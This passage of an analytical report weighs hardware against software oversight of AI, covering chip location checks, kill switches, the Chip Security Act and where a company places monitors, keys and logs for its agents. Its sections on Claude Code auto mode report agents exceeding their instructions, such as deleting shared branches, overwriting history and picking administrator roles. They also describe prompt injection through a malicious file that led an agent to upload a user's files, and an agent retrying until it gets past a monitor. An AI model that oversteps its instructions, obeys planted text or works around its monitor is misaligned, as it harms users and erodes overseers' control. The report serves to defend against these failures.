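| Requires research and development | Counting FLOP on the chip | Enclave attestation of AI workloads; proof of how a model was trained; flexHEGs; attestation that resists states | Off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
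| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Network limits built into chips; remote disabling, for political reasons |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the lower half of the table. Those in the top row depend largely on cooperation or site access. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

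The ratings come from published literature, not new tests, and some of the evidence is already out of date. Ansari rates enclaves lower partly because they couldn't cover several GPUs at once, but Asad and Grunseid have since measured protected workloads on eight. Multi-GPU support doesn't protect enclaves from an owner with physical access, so the rating for treaty use may still be right.

Even perfect hardware could end up measuring the wrong thing. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, so a fixed limit on FLOP becomes less useful over time. They can also split training into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory be split into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

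### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Export controls raise a simpler question, which is whether a chip is still in the country to which the manufacturer sold it. A trusted server can send the chip a random challenge and time the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply time t sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × t ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be congested. According to Ansari, earlier researchers estimated that a few dozen such servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

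A location check locates whatever holds the signing key. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, a cheap computer in Singapore can respond in the chip's place while the chip runs elsewhere. The check also can't show who is using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any hardware.

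NVIDIA already has a system of this kind, its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to use it. The customer installs an open-source program that sends readings from its servers to NVIDIA's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that NVIDIA uses these readings and communication delays to assess where the chips are.

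Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations it includes cryptographic attestation, but on the older Hopper chips it has to rely more on what the customer's server sends. A smuggler can also leave the program off a server. The missing reports would be a reason to investigate, provided NVIDIA knows the chip should be reporting. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but that the company hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

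### The dispute over kill switches

Some proposals would let a government disable a chip as well as locate it. Supporters argue that export controls otherwise become much less effective once a chip has been sold. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Remote disabling would make the smuggled chips almost worthless. One scheme that Ansari describes would cut a chip's performance to 1% of its normal level when its licence expired.

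NVIDIA opposes this. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that any built-in control would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He distinguished these controls from optional software that the customer manages, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

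NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that another government can turn off. Days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Ansari considers the political problem harder than the engineering, because remote disabling would give a few chip-producing states, above all the US, control over other countries' infrastructure.

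The security objection applies more strongly to some designs than to others. If chips obey a stop command, anyone who steals the key that signs it can shut down other people's machines. If chips instead need a licence that expires, a thief with the signing key can keep smuggled chips running but can't turn off anyone else's. But if the licensing system fails, or an attacker blocks renewals, lawful chips stop when their licences run out. Longer licences reduce this risk but give smugglers more time.

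The switches seem to take up little chip area. One design places 10,000 of them across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. That makes about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors are too few if each switch also has to resist voltage attacks and leaks through power use.

Supporters have offered partial answers to the fear of abuse. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, letting a group of governments control the rules, and keeping the tamper response separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Sharing control would make it harder for one country to misuse the system, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

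A location check needs none of these powers, so objections to kill switches don't automatically apply to it. NVIDIA's own product shows that it accepts some location checks. But Reber's distinction has become less clear, since the software will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the US.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concerns the location and diversion of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that officials can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

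The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation. The launch of Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that basic tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show that the tracking can withstand a determined smuggler.

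As of early December 2026, the Act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it, with few changes, in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. The report relies on anonymous sources. Congress still had to pass the final bill, as it has every year for half a century.

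The Act may not require any new hardware. The committee's definition includes software and physical measures, and the Commerce Department could, among other options, choose periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable, which would let a customer remove incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. Surprise visits would be harder to evade, and the department could demand them without requiring changes to the chips.

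## The trade-offs, and which functions need hardware

Like the Chip Security Act's sponsors, the software company may be able to get much of what it wants without special hardware. Hardware can protect a function from whoever controls the machine it runs on. But software is usually better for working out what an agent is doing, and it is much easier to change. The company has to decide which of these advantages matters more for each function.

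### The case for software

A harmful command often looks the same as a useful one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches from a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The command alone doesn't show whether it was acceptable, so a monitor has to read what the user asked for.

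Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a monitor, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The monitor blocks dangerous commands that the user hasn't clearly authorised. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain hidden instructions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor judges what the script would do.

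The monitor works in two stages to keep costs down. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions.

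Software is also quick to improve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. An administrator can also add a new prohibition in the product's settings in a few minutes.

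Outsiders can inspect some of this software. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, and users can print the monitor's default rules. The language model that applies those rules is much harder to inspect. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to verify that oversight.

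### How often monitors fail

The obvious alternative to a software monitor is a human reviewer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

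Combining the testers with auto mode would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and people may be more careful when they have something to lose. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. For the company, approving a release is more like approving a plan than an individual request.

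Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks that put things the agent could change next to things it couldn't.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% | 0.4%, measured on 10,000 other real actions |
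| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | As above |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request for Claude to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

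BestHub doesn't think the 81% contradicts Anthropic's figure, because the ambiguous tasks were designed to provoke this kind of mistake. The test's counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the monitor. Claude Code lets some actions go ahead without a check, including edits to files within the project. The monitor still missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. The company should therefore test a monitor on its own agents' work before relying on a vendor's error rate.

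Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, tested how well models resist hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time when it had full access, and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this result doesn't show that auto mode added much.

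Even a low error rate doesn't limit the total harm, because an agent can try again. Auto mode stops and asks the user after it has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If each attempt had a 7% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the agent's chance of succeeding at least once would be:

three attempts in a row: 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20%

20 attempts spread across a session: 1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

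These figures are pessimistic because a monitor that has blocked a command will often block a similar one, and because the 7% comes from attacks designed to defeat the monitor. But an intruder with time to experiment could look for wording that gets past the monitor. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If the company can't tolerate a single successful attack, it needs another control that still works when the monitor is wrong.

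### What a device cannot see

That other control could be a device, but a device that checks addresses or signatures can also miss attacks. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, can contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to work. Anthropic learned from an outside report that instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The network control let the files through because the address was approved.

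Even a tamper-proof network card would have let the files through if it used the same list of approved addresses. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account.

Anthropic's fix was to require each request to carry the session's own access token. A device could also enforce this rule, but only after someone had understood the attack and written the rule. Anthropic put the new check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. Moving a check further from the agent usually makes it harder to tamper with, but the check may then lack information it needs.

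A network device can detect where encrypted traffic is going, when and how much, but not what it means. A hardware security module (HSM) has even less information, because it receives only a hash. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The request could have had a valid signature and gone to the right server. Auto mode stopped it by comparing the role with what the user had asked for.

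Forough and colleagues explain why this problem is worse with AI agents. An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model reads both as text. A sentence in a document can therefore redirect the agent without breaking any login or signature. The agent's authority may also come from text, such as the user's original request, and attestation can't establish that the agent interpreted it correctly. When one agent passes work to another, attestation can identify the program at each step but can't show whether the last agent is still doing what the user wanted.

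For the same reason, an enclave will run an agent with a harmful goal. It will also run a model that someone poisoned during training, and the attestation report will still match.

A language model inside the device could interpret meaning, but it would need frequent updates, and each update would be a chance to tamper with the device.

Speed is a further limit for companies that train AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that most of the enormous volume of traffic in a training cluster moves between machines inside it. These links often have no point where the data can be inspected, and monitoring tools from ordinary office networks may not keep up. This matters less to the software company, which uses another company's model.

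### What hardware costs

A root of trust is hard to tamper with partly because nobody can rewrite its first instructions, so nobody can correct a mistake in them either. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw, known as checkm8, in the first start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. An attacker had to connect a cable to the phone to exploit it. Apple couldn't repair the phones it had already sold, because the code was in read-only memory.

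Security keys have had a similar problem. In 2024 NinjaLab, a French security company, showed that an attacker who got hold of certain YubiKeys could extract their private keys with about $11,000 of equipment. The flaw was in Infineon's software, and about 80 top-level certification evaluations over 14 years had missed it. Owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, a restriction meant to keep attackers from altering it, so the only complete remedy was to replace the key.

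Both attacks required physical access, which an AI agent or remote intruder would find hard to get. The company should still expect to replace a device at short notice someday, so it needs a spare from a different manufacturer and a tested way to move its customers to a new public key.

Hardware can also fail without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson point out that some defective chips pass their factory tests and later produce wrong results without warning. They cite Google's response, which includes software checks, hardware screening and backups.

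Server management controllers show that a separate device can make a machine less secure. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that many server manufacturers use. Anyone who could reach the controller over a network could bypass its login and take control of the server. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. A patch already existed, but each manufacturer had to adapt it for its own servers before owners could install it.

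The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder who compromises these controllers, or the other systems that manage a data centre, may be able to spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating their network and giving it the highest level of protection. The company should make sure its agents can't reach the controllers, and should not rely on a controller as its only way to turn off the agents' machines.

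Specialised hardware also ties buyers to a small number of suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, because intense demand has shortened development cycles. Buyers therefore have less bargaining power and may have trouble getting a new security feature or a prompt repair. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a legal alert, notes that US agencies are banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centres, which further reduces the choice of suppliers.

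Thiergart and colleagues recommend buying critical components from several suppliers where feasible. This protects the buyer only if the products differ internally. For example, two brands of security key that both used Infineon's software could have had the same flaw.

### Why laboratories have to order early

New hardware takes years to arrive. Thiergart and colleagues explain that a chipmaker has to build security features into an AI chip before tapeout, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory. A laboratory that wants such a feature must ask while the chipmaker is still planning the chip. The same draft calls for special buildings and staff who have passed thorough background checks, both of which also take time.

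In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues concluded that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". Their task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would be possible only if the chips and buildings were already available.

The task force exists to promote SL5, so it isn't neutral about the urgency, but other evidence supports its view. Petrie and Aarne estimated that flexHEGs would take one to four years. If the SL5 features took as long, chips requested in March 2026 would be ready between March 2027 and March 2030, so even a laboratory that started immediately could miss the target.

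Without a security standard for AI data centres, laboratories also lack an agreed list of what to ask for. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, recommends developing a standard in stages, starting with current best practice and adding protection against state attackers later. But the features needed for that protection will probably take the longest to build, so chipmakers would need to know about them well before that part of the standard took effect.

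The software company doesn't have to wait for new chips. HSMs and confidential virtual machines are already on sale, so its main costs are installing them, updating them and training staff to use them.

### Four questions

The strengths of software and the costs of hardware suggest four questions to ask about each oversight function:

1. Could the overseen party control the machine that runs it?
2. Would one failure be irreversible?
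3. Is the rule simple and stable?
4. Does the company have to convince someone who doesn't control the machine?

If agents could take over the machine an oversight function runs on, the function has to run on a different one, but a well-separated ordinary server may be enough. Irreversible harm justifies stronger protection, because catching most attempts doesn't help after one has succeeded. A dedicated device can enforce only some rules, because it can't judge meaning and may be difficult to update. Convincing an outsider requires evidence that the company can't easily forge, such as an attestation report or records that someone else keeps.

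Dedicated hardware is therefore most useful when the rule is simple and stable and at least one of the other answers gives a strong reason for extra protection. If the rule is complicated or changes often, the company should usually keep it in software that runs where the agents can't reach it.

The table applies these questions to the company. The placements are an inference from the evidence, not recommendations from a published standard.

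| Function | Could agents control its machine? | Would one failure be irreversible? | Is the rule simple and stable? | Who needs convincing? | Placement and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Yes, if the key is a file on the release server | Yes, because a thief keeps the copy | Yes | Customers | An HSM, because it can use the key without releasing it |
| Release approval | Yes, if the release server decides | Yes, once a sabotaged release has done harm | Checking for approvals is simple, but judging code isn't | Customers | People and software judge the release, and the HSM refuses to sign without their approvals |
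| Log | Yes, if the agents' machine keeps it | Yes, because lost records may be impossible to recreate | Storing entries is simple, but choosing what to record isn't | Auditors | Software on a separate server, with copies elsewhere, because what it records will change |
| Network cut-off | Yes, if the command travels over the agents' network | Often, because stolen data can't be recalled | Yes | Usually nobody | A separately wired switch, because it works even if agents control the network |
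| Permission rules | Yes, if the rules are on the agents' machine | Sometimes | Often simple, but they change frequently | Usually nobody | Software on a gateway outside the agents' machines, because staff must be able to update it quickly |
| Language-model monitor | Yes, if it shares a host with the agents | Sometimes | No | Possibly customers | Software in a confidential virtual machine away from the agents, because it needs both frequent updates and protection from the administrator |

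The company could easily leave its permission rules somewhere unsafe. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file to a project, and Claude Code ran a command from it before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's consent. The company using the agents should also keep its rules where neither the agents nor the projects they work on can change them.

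Permission rules don't need a special chip. Auto mode has more than twenty default rules about what to block, and Anthropic expects customers to adapt them. But a few restrictions are stable enough to enforce physically. For example, if the agents should never reach the server management controllers, the company can put those controllers on a separate network with its own cables.

For each release, the company should ask people to make one careful decision instead of many small ones. They could review a description of the whole release and the monitor's concerns about it before they approve its hash.

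### Is an enclave worth it for the monitor?

The monitor is one of the two hardest functions to place, because a well-separated ordinary server might protect it well enough. A simple model shows when an enclave is worth having:

P(sabotage gets through) = c + (1 − c) × m

Here c is the chance that someone has altered the monitor, and m is the share of sabotage that the unaltered monitor misses. The formula assumes that an altered monitor misses everything. The table uses an illustrative miss rate of 10% and compares an enclave that prevents all tampering with an improved monitor that misses half as much.

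| Chance that someone has altered the monitor | Ordinary server | With a perfect enclave | With half as many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 10% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 28% | 10% | 24% |

The enclave helps more than the better monitor only if the chance of tampering exceeds about 5%. Real enclaves aren't perfect, so the threshold would be somewhat higher in practice. If the company is worried only about its agents and has separated the server well, it should improve the monitor first.

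If the dishonest administrator runs the monitor's server, the chance of tampering could be well above 5%. An enclave at a cloud provider is therefore worth having for this company, as long as he can't also approve changes to the monitor by himself.

The enclave makes the monitor slower to update, because someone has to approve each new version's hash, and this removes some of the advantage of using software. In an emergency, the company could let one person add a prohibition immediately but require two to remove one. The separate gateway could enforce these prohibitions without any change to the monitor. A mistaken prohibition would interrupt some work, but it wouldn't allow a sabotaged release through.

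### Does the log need a device?

The log is also a close call. Storing records safely is a simple, stable task that suits a device, but deciding what to record is harder, because someone has to make sure the log covers each new tool the company gives its agents. Software should therefore collect the records, ideally at a gateway that the agents can't avoid.

The company still has to choose how to prevent anyone from rewriting the records later. Its HSM could sign the latest hash at regular intervals. The entries form a hash chain, so the HSM doesn't have to sign each one. If the agents produce a million entries a day, or about 12 a second, one signature a second (86,400 a day) would cover the whole log.

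A cheaper method is to send the latest hash to the auditor once a day. The auditor can then detect changes to earlier days' entries, even if every administrator cooperates in making them. An intruder could still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent. The company can send hashes more often to shorten this period, or use the HSM's signatures and counter to make changes within it easier to detect.

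Neither method reveals an event that never reached the log, so a second record from the network gateway may be more useful than a stronger seal on the original log.

The company already needs an HSM for its signing key, so it may as well use the HSM for the log too. The log alone probably wouldn't justify buying one, as long as the auditor received the hashes regularly and kept them where the company couldn't change them.
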